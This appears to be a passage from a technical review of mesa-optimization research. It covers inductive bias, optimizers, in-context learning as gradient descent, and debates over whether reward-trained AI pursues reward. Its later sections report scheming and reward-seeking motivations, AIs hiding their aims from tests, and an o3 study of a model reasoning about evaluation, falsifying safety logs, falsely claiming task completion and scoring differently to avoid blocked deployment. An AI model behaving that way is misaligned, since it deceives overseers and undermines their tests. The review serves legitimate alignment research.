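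The bouncing itself lowers the sharpness. For example, in a valley with loss ½yx², x is the position across the valley and y sets the steepness of its walls. As training bounces between x = 1 and x = −1, the slopes in the x direction cancel. The slope in the y direction is ½x², which is ½ on both sides, so every step lowers y and widens the valley. Larger bounces widen it faster because they increase this slope.

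Cohen and colleagues average over the bounces to get a smooth path, which they call the central flow. When there is one unstable direction, its equation is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here w stands for the parameters, S(w) for the sharpness and σ² for the average squared size of a bounce. The term ∇L(w) lowers the loss, and the other term lowers the sharpness. The value of σ² is whatever keeps the sharpness from rising above 2/η. The central flow is therefore equivalent to following the slope of the loss downhill while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

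The derivation is informal, but the flow accurately predicted the long-run path of training for several kinds of network. The derivation assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, and Cohen and colleagues leave minibatch training as an open problem. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, November 2026) derived central flows for Adam and AdamW, which tracked training closely in experiments.

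These results add a restriction that does not follow from volume measured at the start. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the sharpness limit from 20 to 10, so plain gradient descent could settle at a solution with a sharpness of 15 only at the lower rate. This limit could disfavor inner search if small changes in the weights disrupt a long sequence of steps more than they disrupt a set of heuristics. Neither paper compares the sharpness of search and heuristics, so the limit could also have no effect.

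### Different optimizers, different solutions

The training method can also change what a network learns. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared gradient descent with Adam on points in a plane. One class formed a cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary between the classes is bent. The paper proves that an idealized gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses only the horizontal position, while a simplified Adam learns a bent boundary that uses both coordinates. The simplified Adam moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the slope only to choose the direction, so a weak signal has as much influence as a strong one. Adam also did better than SGD on six standard datasets in which a simple feature is misleading.

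Muon, a newer method that some frontier training runs use, goes further in this direction by splitting the update to a weight matrix into independent components and making them all equally strong. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) find that SGD learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then adds weaker ones one at a time, while Muon learns them together.

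One of their experiments shows how this can change the solution a network learns. The network had seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output channels. It had to turn each number into the same target whatever the source and channel. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified version of Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network was also right on the other 35. Its shared layer had a rank of about 4, or one dimension for each number. The Muon network had memorized the combinations separately.

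Neither network searched, but the comparison is useful for studying inner search because one network learned a general rule and the other stored separate answers, and the training loss did not distinguish them. A bias toward simple patterns does not always help. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained networks on digits marked with a single pixel whose position revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer and did better than Muon on unmarked digits, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

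The bias depends on batch size as well as the optimizer. According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), noise from small minibatches makes Muon go back to learning the strongest components first. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels in a different order. The Shampoo optimizer produced internal representations that used fewer dimensions than those from SGD or AdamW, even when all three started from the same parameters. Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimizer affects which functions a network can learn in practice, and so is part of what the 2019 paper called reachability.

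These differences seem to conflict with Mingard and colleagues' finding that changing the optimizer had only slight effects. This may be partly because the two groups measured different things. Mingard and colleagues compared labels on test images of the same kind as the training images, while Dragutinović and colleagues found their clearest difference on combinations that never appeared in training.

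### One function, two algorithms

Most of these experiments sort networks by their outputs. But a search and a set of heuristics may give the same output on every training example, and perhaps on every possible input. The small network from earlier has a version of this problem, because it can compute "always 0" in two ways, and that function's probability of 3/8 counts both. In 2/8 of all settings, w and b are both negative or zero, so nothing pushes the output toward 1. In the other 1/8, w is positive but b is negative enough to cancel it.

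A bias toward simple functions can also favour behaviour that looks like the result of a search without favouring a search in the weights. For example, the function that maps a maze to its shortest route is simple in Kolmogorov's sense because a short search program computes it. The function is just as simple when a network computes it with a huge collection of stored rules. The compression argument therefore needs the stronger claim that networks that search take up more volume in parameter space, or are easier for gradient descent to reach, than networks that store rules.

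To compare the volumes, researchers would need a task on which both kinds of network, with the same architecture, fit the training data equally well. They would also need interventions that reveal which kind a given network is. If training on the task never produced one kind, they could construct such a network by hand or train one on step-by-step records of a search. They could then use Scherlis and Belrose's method to estimate the volume around each network.

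An estimate would have to cover all the regions, or sample from them fairly, because the number of regions matters as well as their size. Suppose there were 10 regions of searching networks with a volume of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ each, and 10⁵⁰ regions of heuristics with a volume of 10⁻¹⁰²⁰ each. Each region of searching networks would be 10²⁰ times as large as a region of heuristics, but the heuristics would have 10²⁹ times as much volume in total.

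Reachability is measured differently, by the share of starting points from which training produces a network that searches. Researchers can estimate this share directly by training many networks from random starts and classifying each one by its mechanism. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of the starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which might work when the outcome is too rare to turn up in a sample. If networks that search filled a large share of parameter space but few training runs produced them, the obstacle would be the path that training takes. Repeating the runs with other learning rates, batch sizes and optimizers would then show whether the training method was responsible. For a language model that goes on to reinforcement learning, the relevant starting points are the pretrained parameters and others near them, so volumes measured from a random start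 could be misleading.

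## Transformers that run a learning algorithm on their input (2022 to 2026)

Researchers can find out which algorithm a trained network runs by working out by hand which weights would carry out a candidate algorithm, then comparing them with the weights that training found. They have done this for in-context learning, in which a transformer gets better at a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. They hypothesize that the transformer performs gradient descent as it runs, with its layers fitting a small model to the examples and then applying that model to a new case. The recurrent networks of 2016 also learned with fixed weights, but most of the evidence about them came from their behaviour.

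### A gradient step in the form of attention

A transformer represents each piece of its input, or token, as a vector. In an attention layer, learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer scores every token it can attend to by taking the dot product of that token's key with the query of the token being updated. Standard attention then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer adds the weighted sum of the values to the vector of the token it is updating. Linear self-attention skips the softmax and uses the scores as weights.

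Now take N examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct output yᵢ, and a linear model that predicts Wx. Half the average squared error is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is (1/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. If W starts at 0, one step of gradient descent gives W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. For a new input x_q, the updated model predicts

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

Linear self-attention computes the same thing if x_q is the query, each xᵢ is a key, each yᵢ is a value, and the layer multiplies its output by η/N.

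Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η is 0.4. Gradient descent gives W = 0.2 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 2, so the model predicts 6. The attention layer computes the scores 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6, then outputs 0.2 × (3·2 + 6·4) = 6, the same prediction. It never computes W, so the fitted model is only implicit in how the output depends on the query.

A learning rate of 0.4 happens to be exactly right for these two examples. With (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, it gives W = 4 and a prediction of 12 instead of 6. A smaller rate with more steps is safer, and a transformer can take more steps by using more layers. Each layer must then also subtract its prediction for each example from yᵢ, so that the next layer works on the remaining error. With η = 0.2 and the original examples, the first layer predicts 3 and leaves errors of 1 and 2 on the examples. The second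 layer applies the same formula to those errors and adds 1.5, for a total of 4.5. A third layer brings the prediction to 5.25, and each further layer halves the remaining error.

### Comparing trained weights with the construction

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues presented this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023, first released in 2022). To test whether training would produce it, they trained one layer of linear self-attention on a stream of regression problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. Every problem had a new random W, so the layer could not succeed by storing one answer in its parameters.

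On 10,000 new problems, the trained layer's predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate, and they changed in nearly the same way when the query changed slightly. Different algorithms can give the same predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. After correcting for an arbitrary scale factor, they averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones, and the resulting layer had the same loss as either. A learning rate that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones, and when they tried inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer's errors grew in the same way as those of gradient descent. They also applied the layer 50 times in a row, although it had been trained to be used once. With each update scaled down to 75%, its loss fell steadily and matched that of gradient descent.

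Deeper networks did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Their behaviour matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also rescales the inputs at every layer. Inputs often vary more in some directions than in others, so a learning rate that is safe in one direction is too slow in another. GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so one rate works for all of them. The predictions of a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer matched those of GD++ almost perfectly, but simple averaging of the weights no longer worked, so the evidence that this network runs GD++ is mainly behavioural.

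In these experiments, each token held both an input and its output. Ordinary text does not come in such pairs, so the researchers also trained a two-layer network that received inputs and outputs as separate tokens. It matched one gradient step, not two, because it used its first layer to copy each output into the token with its input. During training, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token before the loss dropped sharply. Copying helps little until the second layer can use the result, which is the kind of obstacle behind Hubinger and colleagues' worry about reachability. Gradient descent still found the algorithm here, but training took about ten times as long, and the algorithm was very short.

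### When training reaches this solution

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) explains the single-layer result. It proves that if the inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution, no layer of linear self-attention can have a lower training loss than one that performs a single gradient step from W = 0. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer still takes one step but adjusts its size by direction. Even when the true relation between inputs and outputs is nonlinear, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model, probably because the architecture can't make use of anything more complex.

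Training does not necessarily reach a global minimum, but Mahankali and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues proved in the same year that gradient flow does reach this one. Together, the two results are a rare case in which theory covers both the best solution and the training that leads to it. They provide less evidence about whether training tends to produce optimizers rather than heuristics. A single linear attention layer can compute only sums of products of its inputs, and the best such sum for regression happens to be a gradient step, so no set of heuristics in the same architecture would have done as well.

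Language models train on a different objective, which is to predict every token from the ones before it. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this case with sequences that follow x_{t+1} = Wx_t. W multiplies each coordinate by a complex number of size 1, so the coordinates rotate at different rates but never grow or shrink. They proved that gradient flow trains a single linear layer to carry out one step of gradient descent if the weights start in a simple diagonal pattern and the coordinates of the first token are, for example, independent with mean zero. In simulations with random starting weights, the trained layer had the same diagonal structure, but with a separate learning rate for each coordinate.

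Even when training finds this algorithm, the predictions can be poor. For long sequences, Zheng and colleagues' formula implies that the layer predicts the true next value of each coordinate multiplied by

x² · E[x⁴] / E[x⁶]

where x is the coordinate's starting value and E is the average over training sequences. If the starting values are Gaussian with variance 1, E[x⁴] is 3 and E[x⁶] is 15, so the factor is x²/5. A coordinate that starts at 1 gets a prediction one fifth of the right size, and one that starts at 3 gets a prediction almost twice the right size. On average the factor is 1/5, and longer sequences do not help. Squared error penalizes mistakes on large values most, so training settles on a learning rate that is too small for typical ones. The layer does predict correctly if every sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, because one learning rate then suits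 them all.

Zheng and colleagues also found that training does not always produce a layer that runs plain gradient descent. If every sequence starts from the same vector of ones, gradient flow pushes the weights out of the simple diagonal pattern. In simulations, the trained layer appeared to do something like gradient descent with a correction that mixes the coordinates. A small change in the training data can therefore change the algorithm that even this simple network learns.

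### Next-token prediction as mesa-optimization

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained larger transformers to predict sequences and used Hubinger and colleagues' term for what they found. In the simplest task, each vector in a sequence was a rotated copy of the one before, plus noise. The rotation changed from one sequence to the next, so a network had to infer it from the tokens it had already seen. The researchers proposed that the transformer does this by reducing

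L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{t′+1} − Φs_{t′}‖²

where s is the sequence, the sum runs over the transitions seen so far, and Φ is a linear model that exists only in the network's activations. This is the mesa-objective in their account. The base objective is the error in predicting the next token, averaged over all the training sequences.

For one linear layer, the trained weights again matched a gradient step almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, 16 numbers were enough to describe each attention head, which had 3,200 parameters. The team also trained standard seven-layer transformers with softmax attention. A probe could read the previous token from the output of the first layer, which suggests that this layer pairs each token with its successor to make a training set for later layers. The researchers then replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them. When the vectors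 had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first hardly affected performance.

The evidence for the standard transformers is less direct than for the single layer. Probes read the next token more accurately from later layers. A network that improves a model step by step should show this, but so should almost any network that predicts well. A second, more specific probe looked for the current token after the rescaling that the proposed algorithm would apply to it, and it also became more accurate with depth. The prediction errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers closely followed those of three and seven steps of the algorithm, even though the researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the network. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the result as a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization.

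They also used the theory to design a "mesa-layer", which solves the inner problem exactly instead of taking one step toward the solution. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built language models of up to a billion parameters around an improved version. For a single input and output, the layer computes

Φ = Σ yᵢxᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ)

where λ is a small positive number that keeps the solution stable. With λ close to 0, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) give 10/5 = 2, and (1, 2) and (3, 6) give 20/10 = 2. Dividing by Σ xᵢ² supplies the right learning rate for each set of examples, so this layer does not overshoot as the single gradient step did. In the full model, the layer finds the solution with a numerical method that can stop once the answer is accurate enough, so some sequences take more computation than others.

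At all three sizes tested, MesaNet predicted text better than several other recurrent models and a transformer with the same basic design, although the transformer was better at recalling details from its input. Like TreeQN, MesaNet is an optimizer by design, but its results show that solving small regression problems at every token is a good use of computation when predicting ordinary text. An ordinary transformer might therefore benefit from learning to do something similar.

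### What the inner process optimizes

Whether these networks are mesa-optimizers depends on how strictly one reads the 2019 definition. A single attention layer hardly qualifies, because it applies a formula derived from the squared error without computing any model's error or comparing two models. A deep network that improves its model layer by layer fits the definition better, because it searches in the same limited sense that gradient descent does during training.

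The network is adjusting a model of the data, so this is a search over hypotheses. The squared error does not depend on the effects of the network's prediction. A network could do this kind of optimization perfectly without comparing actions, planning, or having an objective about the outside world. It would need additional mechanisms to choose actions, and the regression experiments provide no evidence that training would add them.

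Experiments by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues include a small example of a mesa-objective that leads to mistakes on a new task. After training their transformers on sequences, they gave them regression problems in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. More examples made the predictions worse at first and then improved them, but the transformers still did worse than they could have. The inner objective covers every pair of neighbouring tokens, so the network learned to predict y₁ from x₁, as it should, but also x₂ from y₁, although those two are unrelated. Adding a trained separator token between the pairs greatly reduced the problem. In the training sequences, every neighbouring pair followed the same rule, so the network had no reason to learn to treat some pairs differently. Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent has the same problem.

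In-context learning comes closer to choosing among actions when the prompt contains scored attempts at a task. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) shows that attention can combine such attempts in proportion to their scores, which resembles a REINFORCE update. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, and it relies on weights chosen to produce it, as the gradient-descent construction did. The prompt supplies the attempts and their scores, so the network does not have to generate or evaluate options.

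### Softmax attention

Most of the exact results use linear attention, but nearly all language models use softmax, which makes a large difference for regression. With the scores 3 and 6 from the first example, softmax gives weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the weighted average of the outputs 2 and 4 is about 3.9. The right answer is 6, but no query can bring this average above 4 unless the layer rescales its output. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues found that a single softmax layer could not match a gradient step, but that two attention heads could come close by subtracting one average from another.

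Softmax does better at classification. In *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025), each prompt contained 100 labelled points on a sphere, and the label of a point depended on which of five hidden directions it was closest to. The paper shows that softmax attention can carry out a step of kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product with a measure of similarity that falls off with distance. For a query x_q, each label gets a score proportional to

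Σ yᵢ exp(xᵢ·x_q/σ²) / Σ exp(xᵢ·x_q/σ²)

where yᵢ is 1 if example i has that label and 0 otherwise, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off. The denominator works like a learning rate that is smaller when many examples lie near the query. Trained softmax layers behaved very much like this formula, with only σ and an overall scale to fit. They also did better than linear layers, in which a large number of fairly close points could outweigh the few that were closest.

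The same formula also describes a vote among the examples, in which those most similar to the query count most. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues had acknowledged that one gradient step from W = 0 is equivalent to this kind of weighted sum, and argued that the two descriptions differ only when several layers refine the result. A single layer's computation can therefore be described either way. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) similarly found that in-context learning behaves like both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking at the most similar examples. In some of Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh's runs, the trained layer instead attended to the examples farthest from the query and ruled out their labels.

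### Pretrained language models

The networks described so far were trained on artificial tasks that reward in-context learning directly or almost directly. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) objected that such results show what transformers can do, not what a model trained on ordinary text does. They compared in-context learning in LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with fine-tuning the model on the same examples.

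Shen and colleagues' clearest test concerns the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the gradients, so the order makes no difference. The researchers gave LLaMa-7B eight examples from AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied considerably with the order, more than they did when the researchers fine-tuned it with SGD or Adam, whose results can also depend on the order.

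This is evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model on its prompt, but weaker evidence against other kinds of inner learning algorithm. In a language model, each token can attend only to earlier ones. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports theoretical work in which this restriction turns the construction into online gradient descent, which updates the model one example at a time. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the examples are (1, 2) and (1, 4), which conflict. Starting from W = 0, a batch step gives W = 1.5 in either order, while online updates give 2.5 if (1, 4) comes last and 2 if it comes first. With a constant step size, the online version may also never converge to the best solution.

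Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. Two in-context runs with the examples in different orders shared more of these tokens than an in-context run shared with any fine-tuned model. This held whether they fine-tuned the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, where the 2022 construction would put the inner model's starting weights. They could not test every possible part of the network, and the inner model might exist only in the activations, where fine-tuning would not reproduce it. On AGNews, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and fine-tuning needed hundreds of examples to do about as well as in-context learning with a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the language model may use the examples mainly to recognize a task it already knows.

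Their argument from the weights is less convincing. In a model with LLaMa's dimensions, more than 99.99% of the entries in the hand-built key and query matrices would be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. But different matrices can implement the same algorithm, because only certain products of them have to match. A language model also uses the same weights for many other purposes, so one would not expect to find the construction by itself in them.

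Other work on language models points to mechanisms that do not look like regression. An induction head is a pair of attention operations that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Other attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector, from the examples to the point where the model answers. *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that Yin and Steinhardt found that, in larger language models, learning from a few examples depends mainly on the function-vector heads, and that induction heads may be a precursor to them during training. Function vectors are more consistent with the model recognizing a task than with it learning one from scratch.

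### Several mechanisms in one architecture

The same architecture can learn different ways of using its input, depending on its training data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number, K, of Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. They then tested the network on sequences from the training chains and from new ones.

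When K was small, the network memorized the chains. It identified which chain had produced the sequence and predicted with that chain's stored probabilities, so it failed on new chains. When K was large, it counted which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the output changed. The counting network used an induction head. The memorizing network summarized the transitions across the whole sequence in one internal representation, which later layers combined with the current state to make a prediction. This circuit seems to go from the summary to the prediction without scoring each of the K chains, which is one way a network could identify the right one.

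With more varied data, the network therefore learned a general procedure instead of storing answers, as the 2019 argument about variety would predict, although the procedure was counting and not search. Gibson and colleagues also found that, for intermediate values of K, training first produced the general procedure and later replaced it with memorized chains. This fits less well with Hubinger's suggestion that longer training would move networks toward simpler algorithms. Identifying a known chain takes less evidence than estimating its probabilities from scratch, so memorizing gave a lower training loss once the network had stored all the chains.

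## Whether a network trained on reward comes to pursue reward (2022 to 2026)

The transformers in those experiments fitted models to their input and evaluated them by prediction error. A network that searched over actions would need a different measure to rank them. Reward is the obvious candidate, since training scores the network by it, but a network can earn reward without representing it. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether capable networks will come to pursue reward, and by 2026 some had begun to test this on language models.

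### Two objectives with the same reward

Hubinger and colleagues wrote out two objectives for their maze agent, which trained only in mazes with red doors:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise

O_base and O_alt always give the same reward in the training mazes. Suppose the developers train the agent twice, from the same starting parameters and with the same random numbers, using O_base the first time and O_alt the second. The rewards and updates are then the same in both runs, which produce identical networks. The choice between the two objectives therefore cannot affect whether the agent heads for a blue door or a red object in a new maze.

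A very small network can show how starting weights affect what a network approaches after training. The network approaches an object with probability σ(w_d·d + w_r·r), where d is 1 for a door and 0 otherwise, and r is 1 for something red and 0 otherwise. If it starts with w_d = 1 and w_r = 0, only the door affects its choice. After one rewarded approach to a red door, at a learning rate of 1, the policy gradient adds 0.27 to both weights. Further training on red doors raises both weights equally, so w_d stays 1 higher than w_r, and the network remains more likely to approach a blue door than a red object that isn't a door. If the starting weights were swapped, it would be more likely to approach the red object, even though it would have earned just as much reward in training.

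Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with a real agent. They trained the agent with PPO, a policy gradient method, to reach a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes. Then they put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where the line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). If the developers had wanted it to collect lines, this would be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues stress that this can happen without mesa-optimization, and that their experiments do not demonstrate it.

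More varied training can separate the objectives. In another of their games, the coin that gave the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the trained agent usually ran to that end even when the coin was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

### What a reward does to the weights

An agent that pursued reward for its own sake would also do well in all these games. Many researchers expected capable agents to become like this, because training selects for reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that they probably would not. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

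The argument starts from the policy gradient, in which reward sets the size of each change to the weights. The update works the same way whether or not the network represents reward.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the network is processing trash, bins and arm movements, so the updates mostly adjust how it responds to them. When the agent later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button itself. Training has not reinforced choices made for the sake of the button, and an agent that aims to put trash away could predict that pressing it would change its weights and leave more trash around.

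Turner first described reward as reinforcing the computations that led to it, but withdrew this description in November 2022, saying it was not true of policy gradients in general. In the corrected essay, Turner says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction matters for the small network above, where w_r grew although colour had played no part in the choice.

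Turner argues that selection for reward does not imply that the agent will pursue reward, because it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded for putting trash away in a blue room, inferring its goal from what was selected for would equally predict that it pursues blue walls. Theorems guarantee that some reinforcement learning methods reach the policy with the highest reward, but Turner considers their conditions unrealistic, because they require the agent to try every action and an agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

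The coin game provides some support. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and helps compute the updates. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values just before the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When they made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it each of the 114 times it got there, leaving the place the critic valued most. So the policy was not pursuing the critic's estimate of reward. But this was a small network that played one game, and it had no way to learn that it was in training.

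Turner allowed that broad training might be different, because reasoning about reward could be useful in many tasks, while each task-specific habit is useful in only a few. For illustration, suppose a network trains on ten tasks. In each, the probability of the rewarded action is σ(w_task + w_shared), where w_task is specific to that task and w_shared is the weight of a feature present in all ten, such as "the grader will accept this". All the weights start at 0. After one rewarded success on each task, again at a learning rate of 1, w_shared is about 2.3 and each w_task is at most 0.5. However, "the user asked for this" could also be present in all ten tasks, and its weight would grow in the same way. The essay left open how starting from a pretrained language model would change the argument.

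### Reasons to expect reward-seeking

One reader replied that if a system understands its situation well, choosing actions because they lead to reward will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour choosing actions that way. The two policies already differ in training, because rewards rarely measure the task perfectly. Suppose 5% of the coding problems in training have faulty tests, which reject the correct program and accept a wrong one. A model that always writes the correct program passes 95% of the time. A model that works out what the tests accept could pass every time. If it fails 2% of the problems because it guesses wrong about the tests, it still passes more than the first model, but if it fails 6%, it passes fewer.

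The reader also doubted that gradient descent would miss this policy just because the network did not reason about reward at the start. The reader's example was GPT-3, an earlier language model that came to represent the meanings of words, although it must have started with cruder statistical patterns. Turner answered that a policy's higher reward is a reason to expect training to produce it, but doesn't explain how small updates would do so. Turner also thought GPT-3 was a different case, because supervised training gives an exact gradient toward the right output, whereas a reinforcement learner is updated only on what it has tried. In Turner's example, an agent that had learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1, might avoid a blueberry that gives 100, because eating it would lead to updates that made the agent seek blueberries instead.

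Another participant objected that an agent able to foresee the update could also foresee the larger reward, and so would go for the blueberry. That depends on what the agent ranks its plans by, which is the point in dispute. Foresight about training is no longer hypothetical. In October 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its later behaviour. But for language models, the faulty tests seem a more serious problem for Turner, because a model can discover through ordinary exploration that a wrong program can pass.

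In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. A critic replied that the essay's argument fails even for these methods, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that runs a model-based algorithm. The recurrent networks of 2016, with their weights frozen, could change their choices when the better arm changed. On the critic's reading, those networks had learned to model their environment and maximize reward in it, although the algorithm that trained them did neither. Conversely, a model-based method may produce a network that does not pursue reward.

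The critic is right that the type of outer algorithm does not determine what the network does. But the bandit networks are weak evidence of reward-seeking in Turner's sense. They received each reward as an input, and their whole task was to get reward, so they never had to choose between the task and the reward. A language model in training usually does not see its score while it works. To aim for a high score, it would have to infer how its answer will be judged.

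### Motivations that training reinforces equally

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which is compatible with both sides of this dispute. It predicts that a motivation gains influence over an AI's later behaviour to the extent that the actions it causes in training get it reinforced. Mallen restated the model in January 2026 in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which describes three families of motivation that can be about equally "fit", meaning that they all lead to the behaviour that training reinforces most.

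| Family | What it pursues | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence over the AI's later behaviour | They aim directly at what training selects for, or at something close to it |
| Schemers | A long-term goal of their own | Keeping their influence until deployment helps them reach that goal |
| Kludges | A mixture of narrower aims, such as passing a test or pleasing a user | The mixture happens to fit the training tasks |

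Turner's trash collector would be a simple kludge. All three families can earn the same reinforcement, so something else must determine which one training produces. Mallen calls this the "implicit priors", another name for inductive bias. Training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere over a kludge, because such a goal is reinforced in more situations, as w_shared was. A schemer must also reason that fitness is worth pursuing only while it serves its long-term goal. If this extra reasoning never changes what the AI does in training, it may fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

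This clarifies the disagreement but does not resolve it. Nobody has measured how strongly training favours a single goal over a mixture. Kludges may also be easier to reach by small steps, because each part can improve behaviour on its own. Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise, partly because some training techniques can make the motivations developers intend nearly as fit.

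The 2026 essay's main refinement is that an AI could pursue several things close to reward. It might aim for reward over the whole episode, for the return that follows its current action, or for influence in deployment. Language-model training usually gives one reward at the end of the episode, so every action has the same return and the first two aims produce the same behavior.

An action with a higher expected return can have less influence on the policy, because many training methods cap how much a single result can change it. Suppose returns above 2 bring no further reinforcement. A one-in-ten chance of a return of 30 averages 3, so an AI that maximizes expected return prefers it to a certain 2. But the certain 2 brings ten times as much reinforcement on average, so training would favour an AI that chose it.

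The distinction also affects what developers can detect. In what Mallen calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer an AI control of its training process in an isolated system to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that wants reward on the current episode should accept if it believes the offer, but one that wants influence in deployment should refuse, because accepting might lead the developers to retrain or replace it. Training away the AIs that fail such tests could therefore select for those that hide their aims.

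None of these motivations requires an inner search. Mallen notes that an AI could store as habits most of the reasoning about how to get a high return, and Turner's definition of a reward optimizer does not require search. The model also leaves out changes after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that an AI that starts with modest aims could adopt more ambitious ones during deployment and spread them to other copies of itself through shared memory.

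### Reasoning about scoring in o3

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for signs of these motivations in the text. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported on o3, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, on the company's alignment research blog. They examined versions saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is given.

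Metagaming increased over training in tests of both alignment and capability. In the alignment tests, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned that this might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although o3 had not trained on such tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because in a test that gives the model a reason to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

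How often the model mentioned being evaluated also depended on incentives. In one test, these mentions became much more common over training when the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, but not when they told it that scoring below the threshold would.

Later alignment training had mixed effects. The table compares the last version from capabilities training with OpenAI's released o3. The coding task is impossible and tests whether the model falsely claims to have finished it.

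| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Blocked by a high score | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model improved on the log test because it stopped pursuing a good score at the expense of honesty or because it stopped writing down its reasoning about scores. A model could also work out what a grader rewards and then do something else, so reasoning about a grader is not the same as obeying it.

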